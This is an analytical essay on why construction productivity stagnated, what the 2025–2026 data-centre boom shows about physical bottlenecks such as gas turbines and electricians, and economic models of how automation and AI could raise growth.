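Potter attributes the poor record largely to the nature of building. Factory methods depend on repetition, but building sites differ in slope, soil, climate and earthquake risk, and about 20,000 authorities issue building permits in the United States. Volumes are also small. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans a year but only about a million new single-family homes.

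Making houses in a factory solves some of these problems and creates others. The factory has to divide each house into parts small enough for a lorry, strengthen them for the journey and add connectors for joining them on site. Transport is expensive, so a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. That keeps its volume too low to justify much special machinery. It is also hard to save on materials, because lumber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient, high-volume plants.

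New methods are risky on a building site because many subcontractors, such as plumbers, electricians and carpenters, share the work and rely on custom and experience to settle the many details that the drawings leave out. A builder who tries a new method has to pay for fuller drawings and training, and risks a large overrun if one trade misunderstands what to do. The McKinsey Global Institute adds that contracts often mismatch risks and rewards. Bad weather also causes delays that a factory avoids.

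These conditions help to explain why construction improves slowly, but not why its productivity stopped growing around 1970. Sites were just as varied in the 1950s, it rained as often, and houses were no easier to transport. Yet from about 1935 to 1970, the number of homes built per worker often grew faster than the number of cars made per worker, according to D'Amico and colleagues.

### Land-use rules and small firms

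D'Amico and colleagues argue that local control of land use ended this growth. In their model, a large project is less likely to win approval than a small one, so developers propose smaller projects. Smaller projects lead to smaller firms, because a manager can supervise two sites of 100 houses more easily than 100 sites of two houses. A small firm spreads the cost of finding a new method over fewer houses, so it invests less in finding one.

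Several facts fit this account. The largest builders of the 1960s built thousands of homes at a time on sites of more than 5,000 acres, and the share of homes in large projects has since fallen by over a third. Firms with fewer than five employees employ two fifths of workers in single-family homebuilding but only 2 percent in manufacturing. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Until about 1960, patenting in construction followed the same trend as in other industries, but after 1970 patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing and fell in construction.

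Garcia and Molloy found a similar link with regulation when they estimated productivity growth by state and city from 1980 to 2019. Growth was weakest where rules were strict, and slow permits had the strongest association with weak growth of the rules they examined. Goldman Sachs estimates that tighter regulation has taken 0.7 percentage points a year off construction productivity growth since the 1960s, almost cancelling the 0.8 points that new technology added.

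But these are correlations, and large firms may be productive for reasons other than their size. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if half of the link between size and productivity is causal, homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. That large gain would still leave construction far behind manufacturing, where productivity rose ninefold.

The rules can explain at most part of the slow growth in productivity, because homes per worker barely grew between 1900 and 1940, before most of these controls existed. Garcia and Molloy estimate that even in the best-performing states, such as South Carolina and Montana, productivity grew only about 1 percent a year, whereas a ninefold rise over 70 years requires about 3 percent a year.

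Construction productivity has also fallen in countries with quite different planning systems. It fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries that Goolsbee and Syverson checked. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (2026) attributes about half the rise in construction prices since 1996, in the United States and abroad, to falling total factor productivity. American land-use law cannot have caused the declines abroad, although other countries have restrictive rules of their own.

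### Factory-built housing

Prefabrication comes closest to a direct test of whether factory methods work for buildings. At its peak in the 1960s it supplied about a third of new American homes, according to Goldman Sachs, but it now supplies about 5 percent.

The best-known recent attempt to revive factory-built housing was Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015. It raised about $2 billion to bring design, manufacturing and construction into one firm, which should have overcome the problem of fragmented trades. Its bankruptcy in 2021 shows that money and integration are not enough, but one badly run company cannot settle whether the method works. A housing factory has to pay for its machines whether or not orders arrive, while a conventional builder can hire fewer subcontractors when demand falls.

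Sweden provides a better test because its prefabrication industry is mature. Swedish companies borrowed the idea from the United States in the 1920s, during a long housing shortage, according to Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track*. Factories now produce about 85 percent of the country's single-family homes and 30 to 40 percent of its apartment buildings. In *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, Potter finds little evidence that prefabrication has made single-family homes cheaper or their builders more productive. The evidence of savings is somewhat better for apartment buildings, where a factory can repeat the same unit many times, but Potter is not confident about it.

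Sweden's experience shows that factories can supply most of a country's houses, but it casts doubt on the idea that moving the work indoors is what makes production cheap. Housing factories lack two advantages of the Liberty shipyards, which had one customer for thousands of identical ships and could send each ship out under its own power.

### What could change

Construction's productivity growth from 1940 to 1970 is strong evidence that builders can improve their methods. The weak results in lightly regulated states and in Sweden suggest that changing the rules would not be enough for construction to match manufacturing. Rules and small firms probably explain much of construction's stagnation since 1970, while varied sites, low volumes and costly transport explain why even well-run builders improve more slowly than car makers.

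AI could weaken some of these natural obstacles. Builders rely on repetition and customary methods partly because it costs too much to plan every house in detail. If AI could produce complete drawings and a work schedule for each site at almost no cost, variety would hinder builders less, and the trades could coordinate their work with less guesswork. Transport would still limit the size of factory-made parts, and a local authority could still refuse the project.

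Potter reports that construction accounts for about 60 percent of the price of a new American house, and labour for about half of that. If builders paid nothing for labour and everything else stayed the same, the price would fall by about 30 percent. A larger fall would require cheaper materials or land.

Low productivity limits output most when workers are scarce. An average new American house is about 2,500 square feet. At 86.5 labour hours per 100 square feet, it takes roughly 2,200 hours to build, a little more than one person's working year. If robots could do that work, builders could build more houses by adding robots, even if each house still took as many hours as it did in 1962.

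## What the data-centre boom shows about physical bottlenecks

Few building projects are as well funded or as urgent as data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Their owners are competing to offer the most capable AI, and they need data centres to train and sell it. The American boom of 2025 and 2026 is therefore a good test of how fast people can expand physical production when cost is a secondary concern.

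US spending on data-centre construction tripled in two years and passed $6.5 billion in July 2026, the highest monthly figure on record, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Construction's Data Center Gamble* (Erlich 2026). That is a doubling about every 15 months. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Data centres still make up only 9 percent of private non-residential construction, and spending on offices, factories and commercial buildings fell over the same period. One branch of construction can grow this fast partly by taking on workers and equipment that other branches have stopped using, which construction as a whole cannot do.

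### The queue for gas turbines

Electricity supply has been harder to expand. Many developers and power companies want gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator and can run at any hour. The largest makers are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. In the third quarter of 2025, GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts (GW) of turbines under contract (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). By mid-2026 it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In the second quarter of 2026 the company signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

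These waits consist largely of queueing. If a factory fills its orders in turn, then

waiting time = orders ahead / output per year.

GE Vernova (2026) expected to reach 20 GW of output a year in the third quarter of 2026, and planned to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At 20 GW a year, it would need 5.8 years to deliver 116 GW. With the planned increases, it would need about four and a half years, which fits the delivery dates in 2031. The wait depends on the amount to be delivered and the rate of output, so doubling the factories' output would halve it even if each turbine took as long to make as before. The same applies to the long waits for power transformers.

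The formula is only approximate. Siemens Energy has orders for 69 GW and delivers 15 to 16 GW a year, which suggests a wait of about four and a half years, but Jaffe gives a wait of about three. Some customers have probably ordered for later dates, leaving earlier places free. GE Vernova's total also includes reservations, which secure a place in the queue before the customer makes a firm order. If the boom ended, some of the reserved turbines might never be built.

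### How fast suppliers expanded

All three companies are adding capacity. Since 2025, Siemens Energy has added enough to make about 30 more medium-sized turbines, and it plans to add enough for another 15. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity. GE Vernova hired hundreds of factory workers and bought hundreds of machines in 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Even so, it plans to raise output by only half in four years. The table compares this with two faster-growing parts of the boom.

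| Measure | Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue from AI chips | doubled about every 12 months in the years before 2025 | 0.69 | 1 year |
| US spending on data-centre construction | tripled in two years | 0.55 | 15 months |
| GE Vernova's turbine output | 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 (planned) | 0.10 | 7 years |

The first two rows measure money, so they include price rises, whereas the third measures physical capacity. Turbine prices have risen much faster than turbine output. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

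The slowest gas-turbine parts to obtain are rotor forgings, the large pieces of shaped metal at the turbine's core, and the blades that sit in the hottest gas. Only a few suppliers in the world can make them, and many of those already serve several turbine makers. In Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, two engineers from EPRI, an American electricity research institute, report that manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and installed those parts later on site. A turbine maker must also test and approve any new supplier, which takes longest for the most advanced blades.

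Building new factories adds further delays. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) explains that turbine makers have closed many of their old plants, and that new ones need permits, trained workers and machinery that other industries also want. Parts suppliers face the same limits. Owners also hesitate to build a plant that will pay for itself only if the boom lasts many years.

A bank analyst quoted by Jaffe expects GE Vernova to go ahead with its expansion to 30 GW only if it secures enough future orders. The company has plenty of cash. It returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of 2026 and still held $13.1 billion. Its planned growth of 10 percent a year is therefore what managers consider profitable given scarce parts and uncertain demand, and may be well below what the company could achieve in an emergency.

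### Grid connections and transformers

Developers who could not wait years for a grid connection sought to generate power on site. Some bought aeroderivative turbines, which use the cores of jet engines and can stand on a trailer next to the data centre. By December 2025 the wait for these too was stretching into the 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*. The airlines' suppliers compete for the same components. Small turbines have remained easier to get, with a wait of 18 to 36 months compared with more than five years for large ones, according to Utility Dive. Orders for turbines under 20 megawatts reached a record in 2025, and some buyers have turned to plants made up of many piston engines.

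Buyers found substitutes, but queues often formed for those too. Siemens Energy's chief executive said data centres had taken so much capacity that many other buyers had put off their decisions. Power companies are adjusting by keeping old plants open longer and modifying existing turbines to produce more.

Demand has also surged for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and for switchgear, which controls and protects circuits. GE Vernova's electrical division took $600 million of orders from data centres in 2024 and more than $5 billion in the first half of 2026. Large orders alone do not prove a shortage. In late 2025, Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova was buying, had no obvious capacity bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the company's investor call. Prolec had put about $300 million into plants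 in the United States and Mexico, with investment due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028. That suggests a construction delay of around two years between committing resources to a plant and its first output.

### Electricians and other trades

Data centres need electricians, plumbers, pipefitters and carpenters for months or years at a time. Erlich reports that six-day weeks and plentiful overtime can raise a tradesperson's annual pay above $100,000, and that technology companies pay site managers more than the industry norm. Overtime gets more work done immediately, but training an American electrician usually takes a four- or five-year apprenticeship, so people who began one when the boom started are still learning.

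AI companies have started to pay for training. OpenAI and Meta made agreements with the building unions in 2026, and in June Google announced $50 million to help train more than 300,000 workers. That comes to less than $170 per worker, so the unions, employers and trainees will have to pay most of the cost.

Some people in the housing industry argue that data centres are taking their workers. Ed Brady, head of the Home Builders Institute, a training organisation, puts the shortage of skilled trades workers at about 300,000 and expects data centres to make it worse (Wilkins, *Data Centers Are Sucking Up So Many Construction Workers*, 2026). Scripps News' *Why AI's building boom may delay other construction projects* (2026) warns of similar effects on apartments and offices.

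But Brady also says that workers are leaving housing because "the market is not as strong". In July 2026 American builders started fewer single-family homes than in any month for more than three and a half years. If data centres were causing the slump, homebuilders would have orders they could not staff and would be raising wages to keep people. If weak demand were the cause, they would have fewer vacancies and might be laying workers off. Brady's account fits weak demand at least as well as it fits competition from data centres. Homebuilders' vacancies and wages would be the best test, because a count of construction jobs alone cannot show whether workers left for data centres or were no longer needed in housing. Competition for electricians is more plausible than a general labour shortage, since data centres need an unusual amount of electrical work.

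### Local opposition

Surveys by Heatmap and Embold found that in August 2026, 75 percent of Americans opposed building data centres, after opinion swung 61 points against them in a year. Erlich attributes the change to the centres' use of water and electricity, the loss of farmland, generous tax breaks and fears about AI itself. The monitoring group Data Center Watch has counted at least 75 blocked projects, worth about $130 billion in total.

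A blocked project may still go ahead in another county, so this figure overstates the capacity permanently lost. But moving takes time, and it becomes harder as opposition spreads. Construction workers are among the remaining supporters, and their unions regularly send members to speak for the projects at public hearings. A developer that replaced those workers with robots would lose some of its most persuasive allies.

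### Three ways for AI to improve AI

AI progress itself depends on this hardware, because researchers need chips to train models and run experiments. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the paper's estimate of the chance that the loop alone could make progress accelerate.

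| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, data and training methods | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | designs better chips and ways of making them | many months to bring the new technology into factories and make a new stock of chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | years to build a factory | about 80% |

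Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production, which involves a lot of physical work. Chip research would come after software research because much of its knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies, and because its experiments are physical.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, since each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, one estimate is that doubling research effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The odds of acceleration are even because that range extends well below 1. For chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, although those inputs include equipment as well as thinking. For chip production, twice as many robots could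 build twice as many robots and factories, so even a small improvement in the robots would be enough for acceleration.

The loop with the longest delays therefore has the best odds of accelerating. Acceleration means only that each step takes less time than the last, so the first steps could still take years. The paper puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for the software and chip-technology loops together, and about 90 percent for all three. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Local opposition like that facing data centres would lower them.

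### Would scarce chips stop an intelligence explosion?

Of the three loops, only software could run for long on chips that already exist. Whether it could produce an intelligence explosion by itself depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power, or compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of AI algorithms with the equation

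rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour into research effort, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier (φ > 1) or harder (φ < 1) to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort researchers waste when many work in parallel.

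Once AI can do researchers' work, better algorithms (A) let the same chips (K) run more AI researchers (L). If σ is above 1, research effort keeps growing with A, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier studies suggest is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

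To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their compute per employee between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The baseline version of their model counts raw compute, while the "frontier experiments" version counts how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models.

| Version of the model | Main estimate of σ | Data from 2020 onwards | Compute prices calculated differently |
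|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute relative to wages falls in one and rises in the other. In both, compute's share of research spending grew while the share going to wages shrank. One version uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Compute's share could then grow only if firms bought far more of it, as they would if it could replace labour. The other uses the cost of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. If firms spent a growing share of their budgets on compute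 even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably could not do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their conclusion depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1, and recalculating compute prices moves the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe the alternative tests as giving similar results.

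The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, and AI gets better at choosing and interpreting them, software could advance a long way on existing chips, and the resulting AI could then work on turbines and chip factories. If only large experiments can show this, the intelligence explosion itself would have to wait for more chips, and so for the factories and power stations needed to make and run them.

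### Expanding with people and with robots

In this boom, people have wired the data centres and cast the turbine blades, either by hand or with machines that need human operators. The boom is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to expand quickly with human labour. Higher spending raised wages and prices within months, but it could not produce experienced electricians or approved turbine-blade suppliers in that time.

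The data-centre boom is much weaker evidence about automated industry. Robots that could do electrical work would not need a four-year apprenticeship, because a company could copy the skill from one machine to the next. They could also staff new forges and turbine plants around the clock. But someone would still have to manufacture the robots, build the forges and persuade local residents to accept new construction. An automated expansion would start with the forges and turbine plants that exist now, so today's queues are a reasonable guide to its early stages, but a poor guide to its pace once robots had built many more.

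## How the slowest tasks limit economic growth

Suppose AI made digital work ten times as plentiful while the supply of houses, turbines and electricians stayed the same. The economy would produce more, but how much more depends on how well the extra digital work could replace physical goods and labor.

### An economy with two inputs

Let D be the amount of digital work in an economy and P the amount of physical work. Economists often combine two such inputs into total output, Y, with the formula

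Y = [a·D^r + (1 − a)·P^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

Here s is the elasticity of substitution, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the importance of digital work. Set a at 0.5 and start with D = P = 1, so that Y = 1. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/P).

If P stays at 1 and D rises to 10, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. As D grows without limit, 0.5/D approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Even unlimited digital work only doubles output, and the first tenfold increase brings most of the gain.

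If s is 1, the formula becomes Y = D^0.5 × P^0.5. Ten times more digital work then raises output to 3.16, and output has no ceiling.

| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times more D | With 100 times more D | With infinite D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | no limit |

For any elasticity s below 1, the ceiling is P × (1/(1 − a))^(s/(1 − s)). This is proportional to physical output, P, so once digital work is abundant, the economy grows as fast as its physical part. If physical output rose by 2 percent a year, growth would be slow, but if robots doubled physical output every year, total output could double every year too. The elasticity doesn't determine how fast physical output can grow, so that needs a separate argument.

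### Evidence on the elasticity

The elasticity also determines how an input's share of income changes when the input becomes plentiful. In the example, digital work starts with half of all income. After the tenfold increase, its share falls to 9 percent if s is 0.5, because its price falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises. The share stays at half if s is 1 and rises to 76 percent if s is 2. One way to gauge the elasticity is therefore to look at something that has become vastly cheaper and see whether its share of income rose or fell.

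According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American private-sector income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The long fall suggests an elasticity below 1. The earlier rise came during the dot-com boom, so a similar rise during today's AI boom would not prove that the elasticity is above 1.

Economists have also measured how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that puts the average elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that can also hand new tasks to machines has more ways to adapt.

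There is still no agreed number. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in their January 2026 slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) and 0.3 in March. A July post about their work on the blog Bayesian Investor gives 0.2. None of these estimates directly measures how well digital work replaces physical work. That probably varies a lot, since a video call can replace a flight but not a delivery of cement.

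### Why infinite software would add about 2 percent

In the starting position of the example, a equals the share of spending that goes to digital work. This makes the formula easy to apply, because statisticians measure such shares. If an activity accounts for a share S of GDP and becomes infinitely productive while everything else stays the same, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − S))^(s/(1 − s)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, s, is 0.5, infinite software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. Jones uses this figure in talks. The gain would be about 0.9 percent at the March paper's elasticity of 0.3, and 6 percent at 0.75. The gains are small because a hospital or haulage firm with unlimited free software would still need as many nurses or lorries as before.

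The result is far less certain when a larger part of the economy becomes infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work receives half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that third would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent if s is 0.3, raise it by 50 percent if s is 0.5, and more than triple it if s is 0.75. Spread over a decade, a 50 percent gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, temporarily tripling the usual American rate of 2 percent.

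These calculations hold everything else fixed. They leave out new robots and production methods that the software helps to invent, and they assume that the people who used to do cognitive work remain idle. The 2 percent figure therefore estimates what free software is worth in today's economy, and is a poor forecast of what AI could do to growth.

### A list of tasks

Jones and Tonetti's full model drops some of these restrictions and replaces the two inputs with a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also discusses this example.

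In the model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and finishes 12 units in that time, so each unit costs $2.50. A machine that costs $20 an hour and finishes 6 units is more expensive, at $3.33 per unit. If a better machine finishes 8 units for the same $20, the costs are equal, and any further improvement makes the machine cheaper.

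The firm saves nothing at the moment it switches from a worker to a machine. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while people hardly do. The switch also frees the worker for a task that machines cannot yet do, so more people work on each of the remaining tasks.

To apply the model to American history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which official statistics don't cover. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They first asked it to list 150 tasks that an industry had needed throughout the past century and that people could in principle do. In the carmaking prompt they print, they ask for 100 and suggest engine assembly and windshield installation as examples. They then asked how far the industry had automated each task at ten-year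 intervals, and took a simple average. They used Google's Gemini as a check.

| Year | Share of private-sector tasks done by machines |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% |
| 1975 | 55% |
| 2000 | 72% |
| 2023 | 81% |

On these figures, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 41 years. In computer and electronics manufacturing, the fastest industry examined, the rate was 4.2 percent, which halves the remaining tasks in about 16 years.

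### How much faster machines improve

From this history and the national accounts, Jones and Tonetti worked out how much faster machines improve than people. Their measure of labour's productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year in the private sector from 1950 to 2023. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the total. Apart from gains due to better education, people therefore barely improved at individual tasks.

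Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, and almost all of that growth must have come from better machines. Capital earned only 35 percent of income, so to produce that much growth, machines' productivity at a given task must have risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. The gap was at least 3 points in all five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined, and at least 9.5 points in computers.

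They also calculated that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already had, the private sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Most growth came from using machines for more tasks, because the remaining weak links would have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. For software, the gap falls below zero, so the figures would no longer show that machines improved faster than people in that sector. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The general finding that growth came from extending machines to new tasks is plausible, but the claim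 of at least 3 points a year needs a better history of automation to support it.

### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated this process over time. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran two versions, one based on the private sector as a whole and one in which the entire economy automates like the computer industry.

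| | Past pattern continues | Everything automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, percentage points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Jones presented updated figures in May, in which growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent by 2040.

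Each version has three possible outcomes. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. When the past pattern continues, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures from the coming decades would not show which outcome to expect.

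The fast version's dates are misleading because it starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate. If the break with the past begins now instead, its milestones would come several years later.

The March paper gives a rough test of whether growth explodes in the in-between case:

(0.5 + x/(1 − s)) / 3.

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and 3 is the initial percentage growth in total output. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. The result is 0.98 with x at 1.7 and s at 0.3, and about 2 with x at 4, the starting rate in the fast version.

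So the economy of the past 70 years lies almost exactly on the boundary, and an automation rate of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7 would put it on the other side. In the January version, where Jones and Tonetti set s at 0.5, growth exploded in this case, though a rough calculation put the explosion 178 years away. The long-run outcome is therefore very uncertain. The prediction of a slow start is more robust, since even the January version has income only 19 percent above trend in 2060.

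### A weak link inside software

Programming allows a direct test of the weak-link idea because it is a chain of recorded steps, and AI has changed some more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

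AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 percent, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent. Before a release, people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish.

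To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues used autocomplete, which affects only the writing of code. They treated each later stage as a combination of material from the stage before and fresh human effort, with the same kind of formula as above. The best fit has s = 0.25 and gives the incoming material a weight of 0.75. If that material grows by a factor A, the output of the stage then grows by a factor of

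[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives 1.54 for the next stage, and putting 1.54 back in gives the figure for the stage after that.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Requests to merge changes | 11% | 19% |
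| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

An infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 percent. A formula with two adjustable numbers fits the pattern fairly well, but Demirer and colleagues describe it as highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive.

Part of the drop for agents may come from counting lines, because agents tend to write longer code than necessary. That does not explain the drop for autocomplete, where the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The release figures are less certain than the others because they cover far fewer developers and vary widely between tools. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, while total use of newly launched apps did not increase. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people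 need time to find the good ones.

A 180 percent gain shrinks to 30 percent even in software, which handles no materials, so AI's speed at single tasks is a poor guide to output in any industry. But the bottleneck is already shifting. Unattended agents raised the number of requests to merge changes by 72 percent, more than twice their effect on commits, because they submit finished changes themselves. The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, so the estimates are weak evidence about the effects of the much stronger models of late 2026.

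### Is past automation a good guide?

Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from 70 years in which engineers built machines for one job at a time. Bayesian Investor objects that AI systems now carry what they learn from one task to another. The data end between 2017 and 2023, which Bayesian Investor considers too early to show the effect. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

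If machines now do 81 percent of tasks and are to do 99 percent in ten years, they must take over about 29 percent of the remaining tasks every year, which is 17 times the historical rate and seven times the rate in computer manufacturing. A general-purpose robot could cause such a jump, because a single invention would cover thousands of tasks that engineers used to automate separately. But Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid improvement on cognitive tests and assumes this progress will extend to physical work.

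Jones points to self-driving cars, which in 2005 completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and are still spreading more than 20 years later. The example shows how long the last part of a task can take to automate, but it does not answer the objection, because most of those years came before general-purpose AI.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where machines are the only alternative to people and keep improving. In a real economy, some other input would become the slowest, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the slow ones. The elasticity between energy and everything else would then determine how much a shortage of energy limited growth.

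Another weakness is that the list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox for tilling the soil. Many inventions fit this description, but engineers also remove tasks altogether. A welded ship, for instance, needs no riveting. A product redesigned for robots might avoid the steps that robots do badly, which would shorten the list and speed up growth. But new technology can also add tasks, such as reviewing AI-written code, and an extra task can lower output when every task is essential.

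Coey notes that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas in practice inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. This incentive would strengthen as more of the economy's costs came from a few human tasks. But it existed in the past as well, so the measured rate of 1.7 percent already includes its effect. The incentive also may not be enough, since decades of high costs in homebuilding have not produced a cheaper way to build a house.

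Coey's other proposals concern AI more directly. One is to treat digital workers as a third input, alongside people and machines, whose number grows with investment in AI. Digital workers would relieve any weak link that consists of thinking or deciding, such as code review, but they could help wire a building only by directing a robot or a person. Another is to model AI research separately, because the paper's model has a single stock of ideas and so cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey also suspects that AI makes research more productive, which would change numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold constant. All these changes would speed up growth in the model, but Coey has not built them into one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

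### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation, but argues that they would limit growth less than one might think, because workers displaced from other tasks can move to them. If 100 workers are spread evenly across 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of those tasks, the 95 displaced workers can join the five on the last one. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. This is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects that by then someone will probably have automated the last task too.

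The arithmetic also works in Jones and Tonetti's model. If machines do 19 tasks without limit, and the number of people on the last task is multiplied by m, output can rise by a factor of at most

20^(s/(1 − s)) × m.

| Freed workers who move to the last task | m | Largest rise in output if s = 0 | If s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | 3.6 times |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 2.9 times | 10 times |
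| All | 20 | 20 times | 72 times |

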